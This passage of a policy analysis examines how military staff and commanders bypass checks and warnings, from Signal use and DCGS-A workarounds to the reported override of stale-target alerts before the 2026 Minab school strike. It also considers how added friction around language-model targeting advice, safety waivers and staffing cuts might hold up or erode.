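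The inspector general's office made no recommendations about Signal in that report because it considered the records problem department-wide. A companion report by the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) reviews seven earlier reports from 2021 to 2024 and recommends changes to the department's information security policies. The finding against Hegseth concerns compliance and does not establish a motive. Convenience is an obvious guess. The pace of combat is a weaker explanation, since two hours is a long time for a targeting cell.

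The instruction was only a written rule, with no hard stop on a personal phone to enforce it. A rule requiring officers to use an approved AI tool with built-in checks could fail in the same way if a commercial chatbot on a phone answered faster. The Signal findings show that senior officials will use a phone to get around a rule even when the material is sensitive, though they don't show that officers have done this with AI tools.

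### Mostly annoyance, sometimes battle

| What people dropped | Who dropped it | Situation at the time | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound of the missile alarm | Console operator on USS Stark | Routine patrol | Inquiry after the attack |
| Chart and watch alarms | Officers on merchant ships | Ordinary voyages | Accident investigations and visits to ships |
| Top-secret part of DCGS-A | The Army | After a failed test | An internal Pentagon memo and DOT&E's annual report |
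| Tool for requesting sensors | Staff of the test brigade | Exercise | Testers were watching |
| Updating DCGS-A during the fight | Battalion analysts | Mock battle | Testers were watching |
| Approved messaging systems | Hegseth and other officials | Two hours before planned strikes | A journalist was in the chat |

Only the battalion analysts clearly gave something up because of the pace of fighting, and they were in an exercise. The units that asked for Palantir were at war, but the complaints about DCGS-A included lost work and awkward screens, which would irritate an analyst anywhere. Routine annoyance explains more of these cases than combat does. Command post staff may therefore drop an added step before fighting starts, and if they haven't, they may already be looking for a reason to.

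The records rarely show the order in which people abandoned features, but they do show which kinds they abandoned. People switched off sounds that interrupted other work and stopped entering data that mainly helped another headquarters. They kept maps, chat and their own position on a chart, which helped them immediately. Soldiers could also see why the extra work of checking the false Maydays mattered, since another unit might be in danger.

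This is a problem for designs that slow users down, because the analyst who answers the question on the screen usually gains little from it. The question may protect civilians in a building the analyst will never see, or a commander who would otherwise approve a bad strike. An analyst who never hears that an answer prevented a mistake will see the question the way the brigade saw the sensor tool, as an hour's work with no visible advantage.

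### Why these records make designs look worse than they are

These records over-represent failures because nobody investigates a feature that works. Three days before the attack on Stark, another Iraqi fighter approached the destroyer USS Coontz. The destroyer's crew asked the pilot to identify the aircraft, turned the ship so that its weapons could fire, and loaded a missile. The fighter never turned towards them. The Naval Institute mentions the episode only as a contrast with Stark, whose crew did much less.

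A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 10,000 ships are at sea and that officers on 1,000 of them have switched off the grounding alarm. In a year, 2 per cent of those ships run aground, compared with 0.5 per cent of the rest. That gives 20 groundings with the alarm off and 45 with it on, so investigators find it off in 31 per cent of cases, although only 10 per cent of ships had switched it off. The exaggeration grows with the number of groundings the alarm prevents.

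The exercises and the visits to working ships are less distorted in this way, because nobody chose them because of an accident. They are a better guide to ordinary behaviour than the Stark inquiry or the Signal findings, though DCGS-A and the false Maydays did draw attention because they were troublesome. DOT&E has judged other software less harshly. DefenseScoop reports that it found a newer Army command-post system effective but noted problems with its usability, training and reliability.

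The records also miss many workarounds, because an inspector general will not investigate a staff that abandons a compulsory tool for a spreadsheet and makes no serious mistake. Accident files therefore cannot show how often people in command posts skip an added step. A count of skipped steps would have to include shifts on which nothing went wrong.

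## The Minab school strike and the warnings commanders overrode

Senior American commanders reportedly overrode a software warning to save time during the 2026 war with Iran. On 28 February, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once belonged to the base. The American target databases marked their information on Iranian sites as needing an update before use.

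Estimates of the dead range from 157 to 182. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, checked names and family trees and counted at least 157, most of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, according to *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore). The lowest recent figure for children alone is "at least 123", from a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). The highest is 168, which UNICEF also reported, according to L'Orient Today.

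### From a target record to a strike list

Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite pictures, designate buildings as possible targets years before a war, under several layers of oversight. A former senior defence official explained in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that the record might not be reviewed again until a commander considers a strike. A record that was correct when an analyst wrote it can therefore be wrong by the time someone uses it.

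These records are officially kept in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), should automate much of that work but is years late, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a June Bloomberg report. Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

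When a command plans strikes, analysts update the relevant records. Doctrine allows but does not require the command to request target vetting, a check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A senior officer then approves the target for the strike list. People briefed on the preliminary investigation into the Minab strike told The New York Times (2026) that officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the coordinates from outdated DIA data.

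CENTCOM reviewed targets before the war, but The Decoder reports it is unclear whether anyone started the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip that vetting before the first day of a new campaign.

### Warnings in both databases

On 7 July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed the warnings, citing three people familiar with the decisions. Senior officials had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", in CNN's words as quoted in Reed's *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). Commanders added the targets to a strike list anyway. Two of the three sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision directly contributed to the strike on the school, according to CNN's follow-up later that month, Cohen's *US military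 hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), a Turkish outlet's account of the CNN report, describes the warnings most fully. Both MIDB and MARS indicated that information needed updating before use, and a target could enter a strike list only with a senior officer's approval. The record for the base beside the school was more than ten years old.

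In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base shared a compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025, about two months before the strike, shows dozens of children playing in the yard. An analyst who looked at the December image with any care would probably have questioned the target.

But according to The Decoder, the military had already reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. An image from about 2019 would already have shown the fence, so its age can't be the whole explanation. Somebody may have looked at it without asking what the fence meant, or used it only to place the coordinates.

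### Thousands of records and not enough time

Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers for targets in the last stage before the war and for weeks after it began, according to a summary of CNN's reporting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (Yuan, 2026, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*). Analysts had thousands of records to update and began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that could most directly threaten American forces. Fixed sites had lower priority, and analysts had not reached many of them when the war started.

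This order made some sense because a launcher has probably moved since last month's picture, while most naval bases are where they were ten years ago. It also protected American troops first. But it took no account of how many civilians might be near a site, and a building at the same coordinates can come to be used by completely different people.

Commanders then had to decide what to do with the records that analysts had not reached. They could have left those sites off the first day's list. Lack of time explains the unfinished updates better than it explains the approvals, because buildings stay where they are. Waiting did have a real disadvantage, since a first strike achieves surprise only once, and boats and crews at a naval base might have dispersed by the second day. But the United States and Israel chose when to attack, so the enemy did not set the deadline.

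Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. He said targeting was a neglected career field that had declined over two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs.

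Commanders may have dismissed the warnings more easily because they were used to old data. The Decoder reports that target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. But no source says that commanders had become habituated to the warnings, and "expediency" suggests that they understood them and decided to accept the risk.

### The analyst's note

One analyst had identified the building as a school years earlier, according to an Associated Press story in the Iron Mountain Daily News (2026). The Decoder dates the analyst's note to 2019. The analyst entered it in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, so it never reached the commanders. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the target database.

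Only the less informative of the two warnings reached commanders. The databases showed that a record was old, which was true of a great many records, while the note identified a particular building as a school. A commander in a hurry could accept an old record as a general risk of war, but would have found it much harder to approve a strike on a building identified as a school. The note failed at the first factor in the earlier chain of probabilities because it never appeared when commanders were making the decision.

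The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope software could compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and pass any conflict to a person. This would be a form of selective friction. An officer would see "a public map shows a school here" for a few sites instead of "this record is old" for thousands. The check would still miss schools that no public map shows.

A target's warning may disappear once the target is on the list. In a July letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) refers to the school's inclusion on "lists of verified targets". If the military also used that label, an officer who received the list would have had a reason to trust records that the databases had marked as needing a check.

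### How much AI contributed

Sources disagree about AI's role in the strike. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human error, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Bloomberg's September investigation cites officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased internal review, who described a cascade of preventable failures, including over-reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the same investigation, lists the other causes as flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts.

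Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true even if Bloomberg's account is right, because software can process an old record as designed while officers wrongly assume it has also checked the record.

The law professor Rebecca Crootof blames the institution in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026). She recalls American strikes that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. The Pentagon made those mistakes without a language model, but AI could make them more frequent by producing targets faster than people can check them, which is how Defense One interpreted the Minab strike in March.

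Earlier reports cited by The Decoder say Claude, which was still part of Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but they do not establish that it suggested the school. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

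### What officials have confirmed

The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), so most of the story relies on anonymous sources.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| The attack "correlated" with American strikes on the neighbouring base | The US government, in a statement cited by Airwars |
| Old intelligence or an American mistake may have been the cause | President Trump, who called it "possible" but also questioned the evidence |
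| An American missile hit the school because of outdated data | Unnamed people briefed on the preliminary findings, in several news outlets |
| An analyst's note sat in an unconnected tool | Unnamed people familiar with the investigation, in Bloomberg's June report |
| Commanders bypassed warnings in the databases | Three unnamed sources, in CNN's report |
| They did so for "expediency" | Two of those three sources |
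| Over-reliance on AI contributed | Unnamed officials involved in the internal review, in Bloomberg's September report |

The claim about outdated data is the best supported of the unconfirmed claims because several newsrooms reported it and the satellite images agree with it, though different reporters may have spoken to the same people. The claim about the warnings is specific and plausible, but it comes from one newsroom. Some sources may also have reasons to favour one explanation, since blaming commanders takes attention away from the agency that kept the old records, and blaming the databases takes attention away from commanders.

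In May, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said on the record that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Cohen reports that, according to members of Congress, a general from outside CENTCOM had submitted a first version of the report in April, and CENTCOM, whose own decisions were in question, then held on to it. An unnamed US official told CNN that the report was delayed for further investigation because the failures went back years and involved many layers.

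The usual intelligence review did not fill the gap. Analysts normally assess the damage from a strike in three stages. After the Minab strike, they finished the first two within a week, and the results indicated that the United States had hit the school. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts would have reviewed all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. The same official said the independent investigation was meant to replace this stage. Cohen's sources disagreed, saying both could have gone ahead together.

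They also said that CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, even though commanders were still launching strikes. Officers elsewhere in the command could read in the press that someone had overridden a warning about old data, but they could not study how it happened, which made it harder for them to learn when a warning deserves attention.

### Whether a hard stop would have held

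The success of a block on every target with an outdated record would have depended on who could lift it. The software already required a senior officer to approve additions to the strike list, but Harici's account does not make clear whether this applied to every target or only to those with warnings. If every target needed approval, the message about old data was a soft warning that officers could pass during routine approval. If only targets with warnings needed it, the military already had a hard stop, and senior officers lifted it.

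The result was the same in either case, because the people with authority to go ahead were also under pressure to produce targets. A second block that the same people could override would have added one more click. It might have had some effect if it had required a named officer to accept the risk for each site separately, since approving a whole list feels less personal than signing for one building. But an officer with hundreds of sites to sign for could soon start signing without reading.

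A block could instead open only after someone attached a recent image and recorded the building's current use, so rank alone would not be enough to open it. Analysts in a hurry could still attach the image without studying it, and the earlier reviews of the Minab building show that people can look at a site and leave a wrong record in place. Commanders could also order the software's administrators to suspend the rule for the opening of a war. A hard stop would have made the override slower and more visible, but there is little reason here to think it would have made the override impossible.

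### Who would have done the re-check

Any such block also needs people to carry out the check. Hegseth's cuts before the war reduced CENTCOM's team of civilian-casualty specialists from ten people to one full-time employee, according to Harici. Its sources said the remaining staff did all they could but lacked resources. The Pentagon's central office for protecting civilians shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, and officials told The Intercept (2026) that the office could not investigate the Minab strike.

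These specialists did not maintain the target databases, so the cuts do not explain why the record was old. Intelligence analysts would have done most of the updating, and they were busy with mobile targets. But the cuts did remove people who might have noticed a school beside a base or argued for leaving out sites that nobody had checked.

An example with invented numbers shows how the missing staff could matter. Suppose the first day's list contained 400 fixed sites with outdated records, two of which had become schools or clinics. If a specialist needed 15 minutes to compare each record with the latest picture, the whole list would take 100 hours. Ten specialists could finish in one ten-hour day, but one specialist would need ten such days.

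The work comes to 50 hours for each civilian site found, if the specialists miss neither. That is little time to spend to avoid a missile strike on a school full of children. But 398 of the 400 checks would confirm that the target was still military, so a commander who judged the re-checks only by how often they changed anything would see a delay that was useless 99.5 per cent of the time. If a proper check took two hours, even the full team would need eight days, and the commander would have to plan the checks well before the war or strike fewer places on the first day.

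### From old records to language-model advice

The warnings in MIDB and MARS concerned the age of data. They were not designed to make an officer reconsider a language model's recommendation, so the strike provides no direct evidence about cognitive forcing functions.

Still, an officer can verify the age of a record in seconds, and a new satellite picture can show what has changed. Whether a model's summary has misread its sources is a vaguer question and usually takes longer to answer. If commanders in a hurry set aside the simpler warning, they would probably be no more likely to heed a design that prompts them to doubt a well-written paragraph.

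A language model could also omit such a warning without anyone choosing to override it. If the model summarized an old record as "an IRGC naval facility", the reader would see a present-tense claim with no date. According to public accounts, the Minab warnings were in the databases that analysts used to develop targets, but these accounts do not establish whether an officer looking at the same site in Maven would have seen them. The software would have to include each record's date in every summary and list made from it for the warning to reach that officer.

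## Waivers, exceptions and staff cuts

Commanders overrode the database warnings before the Minab strike, but the rule behind the warnings stayed in place for the next target. An institution can remove the rule itself, usually without breaking any law. It may grant a waiver, write an exception that units come to rely on, adopt a policy of treating checks as obstacles, or redesign the software after users complain. Sometimes it keeps the step but loses the staff who carry it out.

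### Self-defence strikes in Syria

A strike cell is a command post that directs aircraft, drones and artillery against targets on the ground. *Civilian Deaths Mounted as Secret Unit Pounded ISIS* (The New York Times, 2021) describes one called Talon Anvil, which worked against the Islamic State in Syria between 2014 and 2019. The cell sometimes had fewer than 20 people but played an outsize part in a campaign that used 112,000 bombs and missiles. The newspaper reported that it sidestepped safeguards and repeatedly killed people who had no role in the war, including farmers and families fleeing the fighting.

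The cell used a shortcut in the rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may use force. Approval for a planned strike can take hours, days or even weeks. Troops facing an attack or an imminent threat of one may call in a strike much faster to defend themselves or allied forces. According to the Times, the cell began to claim self-defence for nearly every strike, even when the target was miles from any fighting. In an earlier Times article about the task force behind the cell, an Air Force officer who had reviewed its strikes said that about 80 per cent were being claimed as self-defence by late 2018.

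Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force master sergeant who had directed air strikes, disputed this account in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). He says every strike, including one in self-defence, requires a positively identified target and a check on the risk to civilians. Gun trucks closing in on friendly troops are a threat even when still miles away, and no rule sets a distance beyond which they stop being one. Bryant also quotes a 2018 review of civilian casualties from American air strikes, which found that letting lower-level commanders approve strikes "did not directly cause any increase in civilian casualties".

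That review covered 2015 to 2017, before the year of the 80 per cent figure, and its finding is about who approved the strikes, not how the cell classified them. Bryant is more persuasive on the law. If the threats were real, the cell used the exception as intended. Judging whether they were real requires the intelligence behind each strike, which is mostly secret.

An exception can remove most of a check's effect even if nobody abuses it. If a design adds friction only to the slower approval process, and four-fifths of strikes take the faster route, most strikes never go through the added step. In the earlier chain of probabilities, the step caught 18 out of 100 errors. It would now catch fewer than four (0.16 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.036), assuming that errors are equally common on both routes. The officers who still saw the step might do it as carefully as before, so a survey of them would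 show no decline.

AI advice could also influence which approval route a strike takes. Bryant gives the example of a car driving down a road, which would not be a lawful target without further evidence, such as intercepted messages or vetted intelligence on the people inside. If a language model summarised those messages and overstated the passengers' intentions, that one mistake would both make the car a target and move the strike to the route with fewer checks. A designer could put the added step where an officer declares self-defence, but it would then delay help for troops who really are under fire.

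### The waiver in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons contain a more formal exception. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is apparently still the version in force. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update it. That deadline passed in early September, and no new version seems to have become public by early December.

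Under the directive, three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary may waive this review in "cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes.

The waiver covers only the senior review, so the directive's rules on testing and on the operator's screen still apply. The screen must make clear what the operator has to do and what the system will do, report the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or obtain "additional operator input". This is the closest the directive comes to requiring a design that slows users down. But a waiver would remove the review in which senior officials verify that the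 screen and the training let operators exercise judgement.

It is unclear how often the department has used the waiver. In 2019, a spokesperson said that no weapon had had to go through the review, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Either no weapon had met the conditions for a review, or every weapon that met them had received a waiver. The defence act for fiscal 2026 now requires the department to notify the defence committees of each waiver within 30 days and to give its rationale and expected duration, according to AGORA's *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. The notice may include a classified annex, so the public may still learn little.

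Command-post software probably needs no waiver, because the directive does not cover it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue this, and the text supports them, since it excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". But the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that point out or rank targets for an operator, so it could cover targeting software built into a weapon. Maven, which many headquarters share, would count only if lawyers treated it as part of a weapon system. Even then, it would not need the senior review, because the directive exempts weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the terms are also contested more widely.

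Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the updated directive to make a specific person accountable for each engagement that relies on AI to generate targets. They also want operators to review every such target carefully at each stage. Assigning accountability would take little time, but the reviews could overwhelm a busy cell, as in the earlier queueing example. Requiring careful review also does not ensure that operators will review targets carefully.

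The department says existing policy already protects human control. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that under the directive a human operator has "always been in the loop". The directive requires less than that. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In a June letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a rapid update could shorten testing or reduce that judgement (Gallego (2026)). Michael Horowitz, the former official whom the Pentagon asked to update the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he would still like Congress to put the human role into law.

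### Checks as "blockers"

A policy can remove checks more broadly than a waiver for a single weapon. In its January 2026 AI strategy, a memorandum signed by Hegseth, the Department of War (2026) lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" it wants to eliminate. It also lists contracting, hiring and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. In the memorandum, Hegseth directs the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board "with authority to waive non-statutory requirements". The same under secretary oversees testing standards for autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, so one office is responsible for both setting tests and removing those that cause delay.

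The department's main reason is that it sees military AI as a race. The memorandum states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Models improve quickly, so a headquarters that waits for a long test may be using a worse model than the public has. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth said in a January speech that the department now treats barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The strategy also relies on field experiments, in which users report problems within days. The history of DCGS-A gives some support for field experiments, since a laboratory trial did not reveal the security barrier that later crippled the system.

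User feedback is much less likely to reveal over-trust than software crashes, because an analyst who believes a false summary doesn't know anything is wrong. Tests with known errors can find this problem, but they are among the checks that a board in a hurry might waive.

Ordinarily, a team that wants to skip a test has to justify the exception. The board shifts that burden to the tester, who has to justify the delay once the department calls testing a blocker. The board could still drop only useless paperwork, but that takes people who know what each requirement is for, and the department has been losing procurement staff through retirements, buyouts and layoffs. The strategy also gives the remaining staff more to judge, because its contracts must allow "any lawful use" of a model, which leaves the government more of the work of limiting risk.

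The department does not appear to have published what the board has waived, and the memorandum does not require it to. So outsiders can't tell whether the board has waived tests of language-model tools or mostly sped up network approvals.

Another part of the strategy could lead developers to remove designs that slow users down, without any waiver. The department will base future funding decisions mainly on how much people use each AI system and how it affects missions. A product manager whose tool includes an unpopular 30-second question would have a good reason to remove the question, especially if a competing tool had none. Mission impact might count in favour of keeping it, but usage is much easier to measure than the mistakes the question prevents.

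The White House memorandum does call for rigorous testing, and it gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for national security AI. Michael said in February that the Pentagon's AI ethics principles were still in place, Defense One reported. But officials acknowledged to congressional auditors that projects don't always closely follow the department's guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

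### Thirty days to adjust to a new model

The January strategy also aims to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. This is a particular problem for selective friction, which has to be adjusted to the mistakes a model tends to make.

Take a warning that appears whenever a summary draws on a source more than 90 days old. It suits a model that often presents old information as current. The next model handles dates better but sometimes confuses military units with similar names. With invented numbers, 1,000 summaries might look like this:

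| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong summaries that set off the warning | 27 | 4 |
| Sound summaries that set off the warning | 100 | 123 |
| Warnings that are true | 21% | 3% |
| Wrong summaries with no warning | 13 | 16 |

The new model makes half as many mistakes, but more of them come without a warning. Officers who relied on the warning to decide what to check would miss more errors than before. They would also see about 31 false alarms for each true one, up from about four, which gives them good reason to ignore the warnings.

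Adjusting the warning requires knowing how the new model fails. At a 2 per cent error rate, collecting 100 mistakes would mean checking about 5,000 summaries. At ten minutes each, that would take more than 830 hours, or about a month for five people. A team that began on the day of release could just finish checking within the 30 days, but it would have no time left to redesign the warning and test it on officers, and another company's model might arrive before it had finished.

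The rules are stricter for weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires further testing of changes made after a weapon's first operational tests, to check that they haven't weakened critical safety features. If the new algorithms differ substantially from those that officials approved, the weapon also needs a new senior review. Neither requirement applies to a language model that advises a command post, so the model can change completely without new tests or review unless another policy requires them.

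A slower schedule also has drawbacks, since in the example, keeping the old model for another two months would mean twice as many wrong summaries. A headquarters could use the new model at once and have officers check a random sample of its work until someone has adjusted the warning. Questions that don't depend on a particular kind of error, such as one asking an officer to name an assumption behind a plan, would need less adjustment.

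### Fewer people to carry out the checks

An institution can weaken a check by cutting the staff who perform it, even if it never decides to change the check itself. If a strike needs a specialist's approval and the headquarters cuts most of its specialists, as CENTCOM did with its civilian-casualty team, each approval takes longer. A commander who then waives the approval may be responding sensibly to a real delay, caused by cuts that someone else made months earlier.

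The offices that would notice such problems are also short of staff. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that a Government Accountability Office audit found the Pentagon's AI oversight office 70 per cent understaffed. Nearly half of the department's plan for responsible AI is unfinished, and its main coordinating council went months without meeting. These figures are second-hand and do not show that any particular check lapsed.

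The Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut funding for DOT&E, the independent testing office, by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). DOT&E recorded the 930 false Maydays and the brigade that went back to a spreadsheet. With fewer testers at exercises, more workarounds like the spreadsheet would go unrecorded, and test reports would make the software look better than it is.

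### How Microsoft cut its permission prompts

Windows Vista is a civilian example of redesign after complaints, and the data on it are unusually good. Vista, released to the public in 2007, interrupted users to ask for their approval before any change to the system. Computerworld later wrote that people hated the prompts. One user complained to Microsoft about constantly having to confirm commands they had just given.

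Microsoft published its own figures in late 2008. Fathi's *User Account Control* reports that prompts appeared in half of all sessions in the first months, and later in a third. A session lasted from logging on to logging off, up to 24 hours. Home users with administrator rights approved 89 per cent of the prompts, and 91 per cent after an update. Some expert users had turned the feature off, although the setting was hard to find.

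Fathi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of the work, worried that people were approving prompts out of habit. The approval rate alone can't prove this, but a laboratory study gives stronger evidence. Only 13 per cent of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared, and some did not remember seeing one.

The prompts did more good among software makers. Many programs had requested full control of the computer without needing it. As developers updated their products, the number of different programs and tasks that triggered a prompt fell from 775,312 to 168,149. Warnings about old target records could be similarly useful if complaints about them reached the analysts who maintain the database. But before the Iran war, those analysts already had thousands of records to update, so they would have needed more staff to act on the complaints.

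Microsoft kept the prompts in Windows 7 but showed fewer. A Microsoft executive promised a 29 per cent reduction, Computerworld reported. Windows' own components had caused about 40 per cent of Vista's prompts, so Microsoft could remove many by changing its own software. By default, ordinary users could install updates and drivers from Microsoft's update service without a prompt, according to Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control*. Administrators could also choose how many prompts they saw. In tests of the new wording, 83 per cent of participants could explain why a prompt had appeared.

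This selective friction is a good way to respond to complaints. Microsoft removed prompts where the source was already trustworthy and made the remaining ones easier to understand. But its figures do not show whether Windows 7 users rejected more harmful software, and a control that makes prompts easier to adjust also makes them easier to switch off. Microsoft knew which prompts appeared most often because customers had agreed to send it data. A military software team relying only on complaints might remove the most annoying step, which could also be the one that catches the most errors.

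### Requirements that are hard to waive

The Barrier Removal Board may waive only non-statutory requirements, so it could not waive a step that Congress had written into law. Treaties and the customary law of war are even harder to remove because no official can waive them. But both kinds of law tend to describe duties in general terms.

| Source of the requirement | Who can lift or change it | What it requires of a command post's software |
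|---|---|---|
| Law of war | No official | Nothing specific |
| Statute | Congress | No known pause or question |
| Rules of engagement | The leaders who issue them | Usually nothing, but they could name a step |
| Directive 3000.09 | The deputy secretary, for the senior review; the department, for the text | Clear displays and controls, but only in weapon systems |
| Software settings | Whoever controls the configuration | Whatever that person chooses |

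The law of war obliges commanders to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, but it lets them choose how. A headquarters that deleted a question from its screen could say, perhaps correctly, that it takes precautions elsewhere.

Congress may soon set more detailed requirements. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, manual control, adequate monitoring data and records of how the system selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association. It would also write the directive's review process into law. The law would then require some interface features, but none of those listed makes an officer pause before accepting advice. The bill would also forbid planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't define that phrase, according to NOTUS. By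 mid-October the House had passed its own version, but the Senate's had not moved beyond committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

Putting a required step in the rules of engagement might be more practical. The rules bind everyone in a command post, and leaders can add to them without waiting for Congress. A rule could require a recent image before any planned strike on a fixed site. The same leaders could drop the rule just as quickly, and Talon Anvil shows how many strikes a cell can carry out under an exception. But ignoring the rule would mean disobeying an order, which is more serious than dismissing an on-screen prompt.

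The January memorandum appears to let the board waive the directive's interface rules because they are not statutory, even though the directive's own waiver provision doesn't cover them. Congress must receive notice of any waiver "under" the directive, but a government lawyer could argue that the board acts under the memorandum instead and owes Congress no notice. Nobody seems to have tested this argument in public.

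No public rule appears to require command posts to pair a language model's advice with a question, a delay or a second look. Such a step exists only as a software setting, and whoever controls the setting can remove it without asking for a waiver or telling Congress.

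## Designs that have lasted, and why

A step that exists only as a software setting will last only if the people who could remove it would rather keep it, or if skipping it causes them more trouble than doing it. Some safety designs in fighter cockpits, nuclear units and hospitals have lasted for years for these reasons. They suggest that a step survives when it triggers few nuisance alarms, people can't easily evade its enforcement, and leaders take it seriously. Designers can also reduce the burden by prompting users only when something looks wrong, or by moving the check to before the rush begins.

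### A system that stays out of the pilot's way

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they black out, lose their sense of which way is up, or fixate on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites U.S. Air Force statistics that attribute 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Since late 2014, the Air Force has equipped F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control when a crash is imminent and returns it once the danger has passed.

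The F-16's collision-avoidance software compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). It calculates how much time is left before even the best pull-up would hit the ground. When 1.5 seconds remain, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity (Koltai, Ho and colleagues, *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*).

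Test pilots helped set that figure. They flew towards terrain, pulled up when they felt they had to, and rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had acted sooner or later than they intended. The designers wanted a threshold so late that a pilot who was awake and aware would already have acted.

They also ranked their goals, which *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists in order as do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Putting the system's purpose last makes sense because the system protects nobody if pilots switch it off.

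False alarms could easily have ruined the system, as a rough calculation shows. Lockheed Martin counts 12 saves, or about one a year since 2014, and more than 600 American F-16s with the system. If each aircraft flew 200 hours a year and made one unnecessary pull-up every 100 hours, there would be 1,200 unnecessary pull-ups for each save. A pilot would have about two a year, perhaps in the middle of an attack, and would probably never need the system.

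Earlier systems relied on warnings and did not prevent enough crashes. Lyons and colleagues point out that warnings are prone to false alarms and that an unconscious pilot can't respond to one. A conscious pilot may still misread the warning or make the wrong manoeuvre.

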